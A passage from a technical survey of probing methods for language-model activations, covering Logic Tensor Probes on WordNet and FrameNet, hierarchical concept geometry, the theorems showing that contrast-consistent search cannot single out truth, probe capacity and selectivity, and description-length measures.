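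Each variable stands for a list of examples. With one variable for vectors and another for labels, "for all" would normally cover every combination, so the vector for "Gordon" would also have to satisfy the label "Kobe". Diagonal quantification, written ∀Diag, pairs each vector only with the label at the same position in the list.

### Gordon's way through the probe

Suppose OpenLLaMA-7B, an open reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, receives the input "Gordon is a German Shepherd". The frozen model computes an activation of 4,096 numbers for every token at every layer, and the researcher trains a separate probe for each layer.

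The probe first has to find the words for the animal and its class. It uses attention of the same kind as a Transformer does. One learned matrix turns each activation into a key kᵢ, and another turns it into a value vᵢ. The probe also learns one query vector q for the subject, one for the action and one for the object. The vector for each of these components is

Σ αᵢvᵢ, where αᵢ = softmax(q·kᵢ / √d)

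Here d is the length of the keys, and the softmax turns the products into positive weights that add up to one. If training succeeds, the subject query puts most of its weight on "Gordon" and the object query on "German Shepherd". The researchers don't give the probe the positions of these words. For a sentence with two clauses, the probe extracts two subjects and two objects.

Small networks then classify the extracted vectors. The network for isOfName has one output for each name in the knowledge base, and a softmax makes these outputs add up to one. In symbols,

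isOfName(sub, n) = nᵀp₁(sub)

where p₁ is the network and n is a list with a 1 in the position of the name and zeros elsewhere, so the multiplication picks out one output. The predicates isOfAction, isOfClass, isOfMacroclass and livesInHabitat work the same way. Two further predicates, isSubject and isObject, check whether a vector came from the right part of the sentence. Because each softmax adds up to one, the probe can't be fully confident of two classes for the same animal. LoVer needed a penalty to enforce this kind of exclusion.

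Suppose the outputs for the name "Gordon", the action "is a" and the class "German Shepherd" are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.80, and both role predicates give 1. The sentence's degree of truth is the product of these five values, about 0.78. To train the probe, the software works backwards from the formulas' degrees of truth to the networks, the queries and the matrices. Manigrasso and colleagues used *LTNtorch* (2024), a library that turns logical formulas into computations of this kind.

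### What the probe learned from and what it didn't

The first knowledge base comes from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. The knowledge base contains 271 animal names, 753 classes such as German Shepherd, 8 macro-classes such as carnivore, and 28 habitats. The training set has 6,014 statements, half of them positive. The positive ones include "Gordon is a German Shepherd", "German Shepherd is a Carnivore" and "German Shepherd lives in a Domestic Environment".

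The negative statements reverse subject and object, as in "German Shepherd is a Gordon". The training set contains no negative statements such as "German Shepherd is a Herbivore", so a probe can reject the negatives by detecting a name in the wrong place, without any information about dogs.

Each of the seven axioms used in training is a single predicate, with no "and", "not" or "if". The axiom for names, for example, is ∀Diag(sub, n) isOfName(sub, n), which requires the probe to give each subject its correct name. Training on these axioms is ordinary training with labels, written in logical notation. The framework also allows training on implications, but these experiments used none.

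The connectives appear only in the test formulas. Manigrasso and colleagues tested three conjunctions:

- "Gordon is a German Shepherd" requires the right name, action and class.
- "Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon is carnivorous" also requires the right name in the second clause and the right macro-class.
- "Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon lives in a domestic environment" requires the right habitat instead of the macro-class.

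The test sentences were new, but they could only include animals and classes from training, because the networks for names and classes have no output for an entity they weren't trained on.

### Scores on the animal sentences

The main measure is the satisfiability score, the degree from 0 to 1 to which the probe's outputs make a formula true. The table gives the scores on the test set, along with those of probes trained on shuffled labels. Every formula did best at layer 8 of BERT-large, which has 24 layers, and at layer 24 of OpenLLaMA, which has 32:

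| Formula | Used in training | BERT-large | Shuffled | OpenLLaMA-7B | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | yes | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Action | yes | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Class | yes | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Macro-class | yes | 0.92 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Habitat | yes | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Name, action and class | no | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| The same, with macro-class | no | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
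| The same, with habitat | no | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 |

For OpenLLaMA, a probe trained on random features did about as badly as one trained on shuffled labels. The baseline scores depend mostly on the number of options. Guessing among the few actions already scores about 0.8, while guessing one class out of 753 scores close to zero.

Manigrasso and colleagues regard the scores for the conjunctions as support for deductive reasoning. Because training didn't enforce the conjunctions, they attribute the result to the logical consistency of the probe's predictions and, by extension, of the model's representations. But the test sentences state both conjuncts. The formula applies isOfMacroclass to the object of the second clause, which is the word "carnivorous". The probe can detect "German Shepherd" in one clause and "carnivorous" in the other, and the fuzzy logic then multiplies the results.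 The formula doesn't connect the macro-class to the class. If the sentence were "Gordon is a German Shepherd and Gordon is a herbivore", a probe that only detects words would find "herbivore" just as easily.

The scores fit this explanation. On OpenLLaMA, the conjunction of name, action and class scores 0.74, slightly less than the class alone (0.79), which has by far the lowest score of the three. Adding the macro-class doesn't lower the conjunction's score, because the probe reads the macro-class almost perfectly.

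On BERT-large, the parts predict the conjunctions even more closely. Suppose that every output is exactly 0 or 1 and that the reported scores use the same "for all" as the training. A predicate that is wrong on a share e of the sentences then scores 1 − √e, so a score of 0.67 for the class means that about 11% of the classes are wrong. If different predicates fail on different sentences, the shares add up. The table compares the scores calculated this way with the measured ones:

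| Conjunction | BERT-large, calculated | Measured | OpenLLaMA-7B, calculated | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name, action and class | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The same, with macro-class | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| The same, with habitat | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.73 |

The OpenLLaMA scores are five or six points lower than calculated, which is within the variation of the class score (a standard deviation of 0.11 over repeated training runs). Both models' scores can be explained without deduction.

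### Frames and false antecedents

The second experiment is closer to a test of inference because the sentences don't state the conclusions. It uses FrameNet, a database of sentences that annotators have labeled with the kinds of situation they describe, called frames. "John lives in Amsterdam" belongs to the frame Residence, with John as the Resident and Amsterdam as the Location. FrameNet also records relations between frames, such as when one is a more specific version of another or presupposes it.

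Manigrasso and colleagues followed these relations to find frames that a reader could infer from a text that doesn't mention them. For example, a sentence about a building has the explicit frame Buildings and the implicit frame Being located. They kept 20 implicit frames, each implied by five to ten explicit frames that had at least 100 annotated sentences each. With fewer than five explicit frames, the probe might have learned some other property they share, and allowing more than ten would have included implicit frames so general that almost anything implies them.

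The probe has a predicate for each frame and for each frame element, such as Resident. At test time, the researchers also scored two kinds of implication that were not in the training axioms: that an element implies its frame, and that an explicit frame implies an implicit one. F1, used for the frames themselves, combines how many of the frames present the probe finds with how many of its detections are correct. Random features were tested only on OpenLLaMA:

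| Measure | BERT-large (layer) | Shuffled | OpenLLaMA-7B (layer) | Shuffled | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit frames, F1 | 0.76 (8) | 0.06 | 0.73 (8) | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Implicit frames, F1 | 0.82 (8) | 0.41 | 0.80 (8) | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Element implies frame | 0.98 (12) | 0.95 | 0.98 (12) | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Explicit implies implicit | 0.96 (12) | 0.90 | 0.96 (8) | 0.89 | 0.94 |

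The implications have the highest scores in the table, but also the highest baselines. Manigrasso and colleagues point out that random guessing already gives 0.75, which is the value of Reichenbach's implication when both outputs are 0.5. Probes trained on shuffled labels score between 0.89 and 0.97, because most explicit frames are absent from most sentences. These probes can't identify which sentences contain a frame, but they can learn that the frame is rare. If a probe always outputs 0.1 for the explicit frame and 0.3 for the implicit one, the antecedent is nearly false, so the implication gets a high value, 1 − 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93.

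The probe scored 0.01 to 0.07 higher than these baselines. On OpenLLaMA, random features already scored 0.94 on the frame-to-frame implications, and the real activations raised this only to 0.96.

As a remedy, Badreddine and colleagues propose the guarded quantifier, which covers only the examples that meet a condition. In their illustration, the condition is false for the first of three examples and true for the other two, and the consequent has the degrees 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8. A plain mean gives the implication a score of 0.83, because a false condition makes the implication true and the first example therefore counts as 1. The guarded quantifier leaves that example out, which gives 0.75. On FrameNet, it would score each implication only on sentences that contain the explicit frame. A probe that never recognised the implicit frame would then score 0 instead of close to 1.

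Even with a guard, the labels would pose a second problem. The probe was not trained on the implications, but it was trained on labels for both the explicit and the implicit frames, and two accurate classifiers automatically satisfy the implication between them. An implicit frame also counts as present whenever one of its explicit frames is. The probe could therefore learn the "or" itself and output Being located whenever the activations show Buildings or Roadways, in which case the inference would take place in the probe rather than in the language model.

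The list of implications makes this more likely. The frames Attributes and Gradable attributes follow from the same ten explicit frames, and Emotions and Experiencer focus follow from the same six. If the labels come only from this list, the probe can't learn to distinguish the two frames in either pair. Some of the listed relations also aren't strict implications. For example, the list has Emotions follow from Project and from Attack, but a sentence can describe a project without involving any emotion.

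### Where in the model the conclusions appear

Manigrasso and colleagues expected that, if a model reasons deductively, different statements would reach their highest scores at different layers. But in the WordNet experiment, the best layer was the same for every formula, and in the FrameNet experiment, explicit and implicit frames both had their highest F1 at layer 8 in both models. They conclude that, on average, the models don't infer the implicit frames from the explicit ones but seem to arrive at both at the same time.

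This is the most informative result of the experiments, and it counts against deduction, though not decisively. If the probe makes the inference, it can do so as soon as the explicit frames are readable, so it will perform best on both kinds of frame at the same layer whether or not the model deduces anything. The best layer also may not be where the model computes the information, because later layers may keep it. All the reported best layers are multiples of four, and if the experimenters tested only those layers, a model could have made the inference between two of them.

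Manigrasso and colleagues also warn that a model may recall a stored association instead of reasoning. Models are trained on many texts about German Shepherds, and the words alone may be enough to activate "carnivore". The researchers present the method as a tool for investigating such alternatives, and they don't claim that a successful probe always proves that the model reasons.

### A stricter test of deduction

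The framework allows a better experiment than the published ones. The text should contain only the premise, "Gordon is a German Shepherd", and the formula should apply isOfMacroclass to Gordon. In a model that reads from left to right, the activation at the first "Gordon" can't contain the class, which comes later, so the researcher could write "Gordon is a German Shepherd. Gordon" and use only the activation at the last word. If a probe can decode "carnivore" there, the model has moved something about the animal's class to its name. The test would be invalid if the probe had an attention mechanism that could reach the words "German Shepherd".

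The name and the class should both be missing from the training set. This is possible for macro-classes and habitats, because the probe can learn what a carnivore is from cheetahs and then classify German Shepherds. Success would show that the probe didn't memorise the pair. The test should also include false conclusions, such as "Gordon is a herbivore", and a comparison with a probe on the starting vectors, before the first layer. If a probe can already read "carnivore" from the starting vectors of "German Shepherd", the layers may only have copied the information to "Gordon".

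Even a good score on all of this could come from recall. Ruling that out would require text about an invented class, such as "Every wug is a carnivore. Gordon is a wug," because the model can't have stored an association between wugs and carnivores.

In this logic, a conclusion follows from a knowledge base if every grounding that satisfies the knowledge base to a certain degree also satisfies the conclusion to that degree. Training a probe and then looking up the conclusion checks only one grounding. Badreddine and colleagues call this method "somewhat naive" even when the training is repeated. They propose refutation instead, a search for a grounding that keeps the knowledge base satisfied and makes the conclusion as false as possible. If the search finds one, the conclusion doesn't follow.

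For Gordon, this means training a second probe that fits all the training axioms but gives "Gordon is a carnivore" the lowest possible value. If this succeeds, the axioms and the activations together don't determine whether Gordon is a carnivore, and the first probe's answer depended on arbitrary details of its training. Such a probe may well exist, because the seven published axioms contain no rule connecting classes to macro-classes.

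### Category inclusion in the activations

The animal sentences are about category inclusion. Every German Shepherd is a dog, and every dog is an animal. Logic Tensor Probes learn such categories as separate outputs, but other researchers have looked for the inclusion itself in the geometry of the representations. Park and colleagues found that related concepts have a nested structure in a model's unembeddings, the vectors it uses to convert its last activation into next-token scores. On their account, the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a refinement at a right angle to it. Adding the refinement doesn't change the projection onto the "animal" direction, so anything that counts as a bird also counts as an animal. A linear probe along that direction would satisfy implication consistency without being trained for it.

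Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, extended the search to the intermediate layers of two Llama and two Qwen3 models. They used five hierarchies: places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the activation of an item, such as "Osaka", to that of its parent, "Japan". They inverted the map to obtain a direction for each parent in the space of the items. They then predicted an item's parent by choosing the direction with the largest inner product with the item's activation.

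This experiment meets two of the conditions for a stricter test. The prompt, "Osaka is part of", doesn't state the parent, and the test items come from branches of the hierarchy that the maps weren't fitted on. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The table gives the share of correct parents for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with a simple baseline that averages the activations of the items under each parent:

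| Hierarchy | Linear map | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Research topics | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| People | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| Organisations | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Organisms | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The researchers kept only items for which the model had picked the right parent in a multiple-choice question, so the errors are not simply gaps in the model's knowledge. A map fitted on one hierarchy often worked as a decoder on another. But adding the directions it produced to the activations changed the model's predictions much less reliably than adding directions from the same hierarchy did.

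These accuracies count each level separately, so they don't measure whether the answers are logically consistent across levels. For "dolphin", the method correctly chose Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but one level up it chose fish instead of mammal. For Leping, a city in China, it chose India and then, correctly, Eastern Asia. Both chains are inconsistent, since no cetacean is a fish and India isn't in Eastern Asia. Each level has its own map, and the fitting doesn't require their answers to agree. If two levels were each right 89% of the time and their errors were independent, both would be right for only 79% of the items.

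A Logic Tensor Probe could learn from rules that connect the levels, such as ∀x (Cetacea(x) → Mammal(x)), which the WordNet and FrameNet experiments left out. Testing on held-out branches would then show whether the consistency extends beyond the training rules.

Another approach builds inclusion into the representation. In *Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings*, Moreira, Marinho and colleagues (2026) represent each concept by a subspace instead of a single vector. The subspace for "dog" should lie inside the larger one for "animal". "And" corresponds to the intersection of two subspaces, and "not" to all directions at right angles to a subspace. On entailment questions with negated hypotheses, their embeddings reached an AUROC above 0.9, compared with 0.49 to 0.69 for ordinary vectors. Because they trained the embeddings to have this structure, the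 result doesn't show that an existing language model contains such subspaces.

Even where nested categories appear in a model, they may arise simply from word co-occurrence. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) observe that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy occur near each other in text more often. They show mathematically that this pattern is enough to produce a hierarchy in word2vec, an older method that computes word vectors from co-occurrence.

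A small example with invented numbers shows how. Take the words flower, tree, bird and fish. Give each word a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other word in its group (plants or animals) and 0.1 with the words in the other group:

| | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flower | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| tree | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| bird | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| fish | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

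The directions along which the word vectors vary are the eigenvectors of this matrix. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1), which all words share, has an eigenvalue of 1.7. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1), which separates plants from animals, has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates flower from tree, and the one that separates bird from fish each have an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The broad division therefore has a larger eigenvalue than the fine ones. This order holds whenever words in the same group are more similar than words in different groups, because the difference between the two eigenvalues is twice the difference between the two similarities.

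Nava and Wyart found the same order, from broad to fine, in word2vec vectors for many parts of WordNet and in the unembeddings of Google's small model Gemma 2B. They conclude that such a hierarchy doesn't require a special mechanism for categories. Their Gemma result covers only the unembeddings of single-token words, not the intermediate activations that Sakata and colleagues studied, where the model may add structure beyond co-occurrence. But a probe that accepts "Gordon is a carnivore" when the input contains "German Shepherd" could be relying on co-occurrence alone. The stricter test therefore needs another baseline probe, trained on word2vec vectors for the same names and classes.

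## Why many different probes satisfy the same constraints

Burns and colleagues based CCS on the claim that truth has consistency properties that few other features in a language model are likely to share. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the loss alone can't support this claim, because for any set of yes-no answers, right or wrong, some probe gives those answers and has the lowest possible CCS loss.

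### The two theorems

Take any feature h that gives each question q the value 0 or 1, and define a probe by

p(x+) = h(q) and p(x−) = 1 − h(q)

The first theorem states that this probe is optimal and that its answers are the values of h. To prove it, substitute the outputs into the formulas:

- Consistency term: [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = (h − h)² = 0
- Confidence term: min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0
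- Combined prediction: p̃ = ½[h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

Both terms are squares, so no probe can have a loss below zero.

For example, let h be 1 if a question mentions Paris and 0 if it doesn't. The table compares this probe with one that is always right. Each cell in the last two columns gives p(x+) and p(x−):

| Question | Right answer | Truth probe | Paris probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
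| Are cats reptiles? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Both probes have a loss of zero on every question, although the Paris probe gets only two of the four right. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to answer four questions, and all of them have a loss of zero. A real probe's outputs come from a sigmoid, so they only approach 0 and 1, but outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give a loss of only 0.0001.

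The second theorem covers imperfect probes. It uses a symmetric confidence term, min{p(x+), p(x−), 1 − p(x+), 1 − p(x−)}², because the original one rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Take any probe and any answers g that it should give instead. Where the probe's answer already agrees with g, leave both outputs alone. Where it disagrees, replace each output p with 1 − p. This has three effects on the question concerned:

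- The consistency term is [p(x+) + p(x−) − 1]². The replacement reverses the sign of the expression in brackets, so the square stays the same.
- The four numbers in the confidence term trade places, so the smallest is the same as before.
- The combined prediction p̃ becomes 1 − p̃, so "Yes" turns into "No" or the reverse.

The new probe therefore gives the answers g with exactly the same loss as the old probe. Suppose an imperfect truth probe outputs 0.9 and 0.2 for "Are cats mammals?" and 0.1 and 0.7 for "Is Paris in Spain?". The Paris probe must give the opposite answers, so its outputs are 0.1 and 0.8 for the first question and 0.9 and 0.3 for the second. The symmetric loss stays at 0.02 for the first question and 0.05 for the second.

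The published proof omits ties. If p̃ is exactly 0.5, the replacement leaves it at 0.5 and the answer doesn't change, but this hardly matters in practice. More importantly, the replacement can apply to any subset of the n questions, which gives 2ⁿ probes, whereas the sign ambiguity of CCS reverses all answers at once and gives only two.

### What richer logic rules out

The n questions produce 2n texts, which can be labeled true or false in 4ⁿ ways. Negation consistency leaves 2ⁿ of these labelings if the questions are unrelated. For 100 questions, more than 10³⁰ labelings remain.

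Implications are much more restrictive. Let A be "Gordon is a German Shepherd", B "Gordon is a dog" and C "Gordon is an animal". A implies B and B implies C, which leaves four of the eight valuations:

| A | B | C | What Gordon is |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | a German Shepherd |
| false | true | true | another kind of dog |
| false | false | true | some other animal |
| false | false | false | not an animal |

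A chain of n statements, in which each implies the next, allows only n + 1 valuations, because each valuation is determined by where the true statements begin. For example, a chain of ten allows 11 of the 1,024 possible valuations. Implications also limit which answers can be reversed using the method in the second theorem. If Gordon is a German Shepherd, reversing the answer for B alone would make A true and B false, which violates the implication.

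But every row of the table describes something Gordon could be. A rule of logic holds in every possible situation, so it can't exclude any row. A probe whose outputs match a consistent valuation has zero penalty for implications, conjunctions and exclusive answers. The first theorem therefore still holds in a narrower form, for any consistent valuation instead of any feature. A researcher needs a label, which is a fact about Gordon, to narrow the four rows to one.

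This is a case of a more general problem. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes it using equivalence classes, which are sets of solutions that fit the data equally well, and observes that narrowing the class generally requires stronger assumptions. Farquhar and colleagues compare their result with earlier work by Locatello and colleagues, which suggests that a network can't reliably separate the factors behind its data without supervision.

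One of the valuations that logic can't exclude may be somebody's opinions, and a probe for those opinions would pass every logical test. Suppose a model represents what a character called Alice believes, and Alice has an opinion on every statement. If her opinions are consistent, there is a possible situation in which they are all true, and "true according to Alice" is the valuation for that situation. She therefore believes exactly one of any statement and its negation, and she believes whatever follows from her other beliefs. For example, if she thinks that Paris is in Spain, she also accepts "Paris is in Europe" and rejects "Paris is in France".

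Real people contradict themselves, so additional consistency rules might expose some of the probes that track a person's beliefs instead of the truth. But if the model represents the truth less consistently than it represents the beliefs of some person, Alice, the probe that tracks Alice's beliefs will have the lower consistency loss.

Burns has replied that there may be only a few such features, so a researcher could list them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Labels could narrow down even a long list, since ten labels that each eliminate half of the candidates reduce 1,024 to one. But some candidates, such as "what a well-informed person would say", agree with the truth on every question people can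 answer, so no label that people can supply separates them from truth.

### Which answers a linear probe can fit

Both theorems assume that the probe's output can be set freely for each text. A linear probe has only the parameters θ and b, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that it may be unable to express an optimal probe or may never learn one. With few enough questions, though, a linear probe can express nearly all of the optimal probes.

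Let there be n contrast pairs with activations of d numbers each. CCS centres the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, so each group adds up to zero. The last activation in each group follows from the others, which leaves 2(n − 1) activations that can vary freely. Assume that they are in general position, which here means that none of them is a combination of the rest. This is possible only if

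2(n − 1) ≤ d

A researcher can then choose any values for the projections θ·x of these activations, as long as the values in each group add up to zero. A θ that produces them always exists, because 2(n − 1) independent linear equations in d unknowns always have a solution.

Now choose any k questions for the answer "Yes" and the remaining m for "No", with at least one of each. For a positive number s, set

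- θ·x+ = ms for the "Yes" questions
- θ·x+ = −ks for the "No" questions
- θ·x− = −θ·x+ for every question

The projections of the "Yes" activations add up to k·ms − m·ks = 0, as required, and those of the "No" activations also add up to zero. With b = 0, the two outputs for each question add up to one. As s grows, they approach 0 and 1, so the loss approaches zero. For d = 4,096, this construction works for up to 2,049 pairs. The four questions in the example need only six dimensions.

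After centring, θ·x+ and θ·x− each sum to zero over all the pairs, so θ·x+ can't be larger than θ·x− in every pair, or smaller in every pair. Centring therefore excludes the all-"Yes" and all-"No" sets of answers, but none of the other 2ⁿ − 2.

A linear probe is not guaranteed to fit every possible set of answers above 2,049 pairs, but it can still fit many arbitrary ones. Burns and colleagues trained on 600 questions from most datasets, each in at least eight wordings, which makes at least 4,800 pairs. A single wording would have given them only 600 pairs, far below 2,049.

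*Reasoning as State Transition* (2026) addresses the same issue using information theory. If the labels are random, a probe's training accuracy must fall towards chance as the number of examples N outgrows the probe's capacity P in bits, with a bound that depends on √(P/N). A linear probe with 4,097 numbers of 16 bits each has a capacity of up to 65,552 bits. With 2,049 examples, √(P/N) is then about 5.7, which is too large for the bound to limit training accuracy. High training accuracy is evidence about the model only when the number of examples is much larger than the probe's capacity in bits.

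### What held-out questions test

If someone picks answers to 600 questions by flipping coins, a linear probe in 4,096 dimensions can fit them perfectly. On new questions, it will agree with new coin flips only half the time, and nothing makes its outputs consistent. A low loss on held-out questions is therefore much better evidence than a low training loss that the probe has found something that recurs in the activations, and measuring it doesn't require labels. Roger's CCS probes sometimes failed this test.

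In the simplified model used earlier to explain centring, the difference x+ − x− is always 2d or −2d, where d now stands for the truth direction. Any linear probe with a nonzero projection onto d therefore gets either every answer right or every answer wrong. This model is the opposite extreme from general position, and real activations lie between the two.

In this model, the Paris probe can't generalise. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, so the mention of Paris cancels in the difference. A linear probe could predict the Paris answers for new questions only if the activations had a further component combining topic and answer, which was positive for "Yes" to a question about Paris and for "No" to any other question. Such a component would be of little use for predicting text. It would be more useful to represent whether an answer agrees with an opinion Alice stated earlier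 in the text, and a probe for that would do well on held-out questions. The loss on held-out questions therefore reveals memorised answers, but labels for those questions are needed to tell whether a probe that generalises is tracking truth.

### Why a hidden layer makes the problem worse

A nonlinear probe can compute the missing combination itself. In the simplified model, let u be 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one, and let v be 1 if the question mentions Paris and −1 if it doesn't. If both can be read linearly from the activations, two hidden units are enough for the probe

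p = sigmoid(s[g(u + v) + g(−u − v) − 1])

where g replaces negative numbers with zero, as before. The expression in square brackets is 1 if u and v are equal and −1 otherwise. The probe therefore accepts true texts about Paris and false texts about everything else. The two texts in a pair have opposite values of u and the same v, so their outputs add up to one. For large s the loss is close to zero, on held-out questions as well as on the training data.

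This probe applies the second theorem's construction to whole topics instead of individual questions. If the activations encode which of ten topics a question belongs to, a large enough nonlinear probe can reverse the answers for any subset of topics. That gives 1,024 probes that all generalise, including one that is always right and one that is always wrong.

Work on causal abstraction has produced a similar result. In this method, researchers learn a map between a network's activations and the variables of an algorithm that the network may be carrying out, then test the map by changing activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm aligns perfectly with any network if the map is unrestricted. In its experiments, the alignment was nearly perfect even for randomly initialised networks, and the maps worked on unseen test data.

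Restricting the map to linear functions helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that even some linear maps combine causally unrelated features so that they behave like the hypothesised variable, and that more expressive maps make this more likely. In one of its tasks, such a map let the gender of a subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. A linear map can also miss the real feature if that feature is nonlinear.

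### Measured effects of probe capacity

Hewitt and Liang tested probes for grammatical links between words as well as for parts of speech. For grammatical links, adding a hidden layer raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3% but lowered selectivity from 6.6 to −0.7, so the larger probe was slightly more accurate on the random task than on the real one. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during training, was then the most popular way to limit complexity, but it rarely made probes with hidden layers more selective. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, made them more selective at some settings.

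Later comparisons also found linear probes more selective than nonlinear ones. In *Probing via Prompting*, linear probes had a selectivity of 40.8, compared with 24.4 for probes with hidden layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama-3.1-8B, for a word's base form and its inflection. Linear probes were more selective on average for both. For the base form, the nonlinear probes were more accurate but less selective, which suggests that part of their advantage in accuracy came from memorisation.

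Truthfulness probes barely benefit from a hidden layer. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared probes trained on labelled data across three models and four datasets. Each dataset had 400 texts, 70% of them for training, and the activations had at least 3,584 dimensions. A linear probe could have fitted any labels on so few texts, so only the held-out results are informative. The linear probes reached an AUROC of 0.904 to 1.000, and probes with two hidden layers stayed within 0.01 of them in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they come from the best layer in each case.

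Adding a hidden layer can make a probe perform worse when there is less data. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) tested linear and nonlinear probes on Hindi, English and a mixture of the two. The nonlinear probes rarely improved much on the linear ones, and they did far worse in several conditions with little data, probably because they overfitted.

A low held-out score can also mean that the probe had too few training examples. In *Before the Choice* (2026), which used 5,376 dimensions, the score on a control task rose from 0.394 with about 218 training scenarios to 0.752 with 852.

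Researchers can also reduce the capacity of a linear probe directly. Abdelwahab and colleagues projected activations onto their top principal components before training. With 80 components, the guarantee derived above covers only 41 contrast pairs instead of 2,049. But the accuracy of their probe for ambition at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B fell from 91% to 80%. The projection also discards directions with little variance, which may include the one that represents truth.

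Belinkov describes an argument by Pimentel and colleagues for preferring complex probes to simple ones, on the grounds that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. This is reasonable if the goal is to measure information about a property the researcher has already labelled, but it doesn't help when the researcher needs the probe to select the property.

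### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures, in bits, how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy, which accuracy alone doesn't show. A sender who knows the labels has to transmit them to a receiver who has only the activations. If both had the same trained probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability p would take −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits at p = 0.9 and one bit at p = 0.5. The receiver doesn't have the probe, so the code length must also account for the probe.

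The variational code pays for the probe's weights directly. It treats each weight as a distribution, and weights that don't need to be precise cost less. The online code avoids sending weights. The sender transmits a first block of labels without compression, and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender uses this probe to encode the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. For K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂, …, the total length is

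t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels from tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁)

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels. A pattern that a probe can learn from few examples gives a short code.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to parts of speech and to Hewitt and Liang's random tags. The activations came from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018, whose layer 0 represents words without context. Lengths are in thousands of bits:

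| Layer | Accuracy, real / random | Variational code, real / random | Online code, real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was 64% longer. Training with the variational code also removes unnecessary units. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random ones. Of ten probe designs tested at layer 0, eight were more accurate on the random tags, but all ten had a shorter code for the real tags. The method is still in use, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

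A researcher could compute the code length of any set of answers from a consistency-trained probe without knowing which answers are right. A thousand answers chosen by coin flip would take about 1,000 bits to encode with any probe, since they have no pattern to learn. True answers should take far fewer bits if the model represents truth clearly, but so should Alice's opinions if the model represents those clearly. Code length can therefore rule out memorised answers, but true answers will have the shortest code only where truth is the easiest feature to learn.

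### Could training favour truth anyway?

A defender of CCS can accept both theorems and argue that training favours some of the probes they permit over others that fit equally well. Every training method has such a tendency, called an inductive bias. CCS with a linear probe tends to find prominent directions, and truth may be one of them. Burns and colleagues made a claim about the features a language model actually contains, so a theorem about arbitrary functions doesn't refute it. Farquhar and colleagues answer that the bias depends on the prompt, the optimiser and the model, and that no robust argument shows that any of these favours truth.

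Some evidence suggests that models have a fairly general truth direction. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on simple factual statements generally ranked answers to MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, better than probes trained on MMLU itself. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes on five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B, and each transferred well to the other types. A probe trained on one unusual form of lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types, which is worse than guessing. Training on all domains together worked on all of them, so there are directions that cover every domain.

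The layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. They generalised to negation only in the middle layers.

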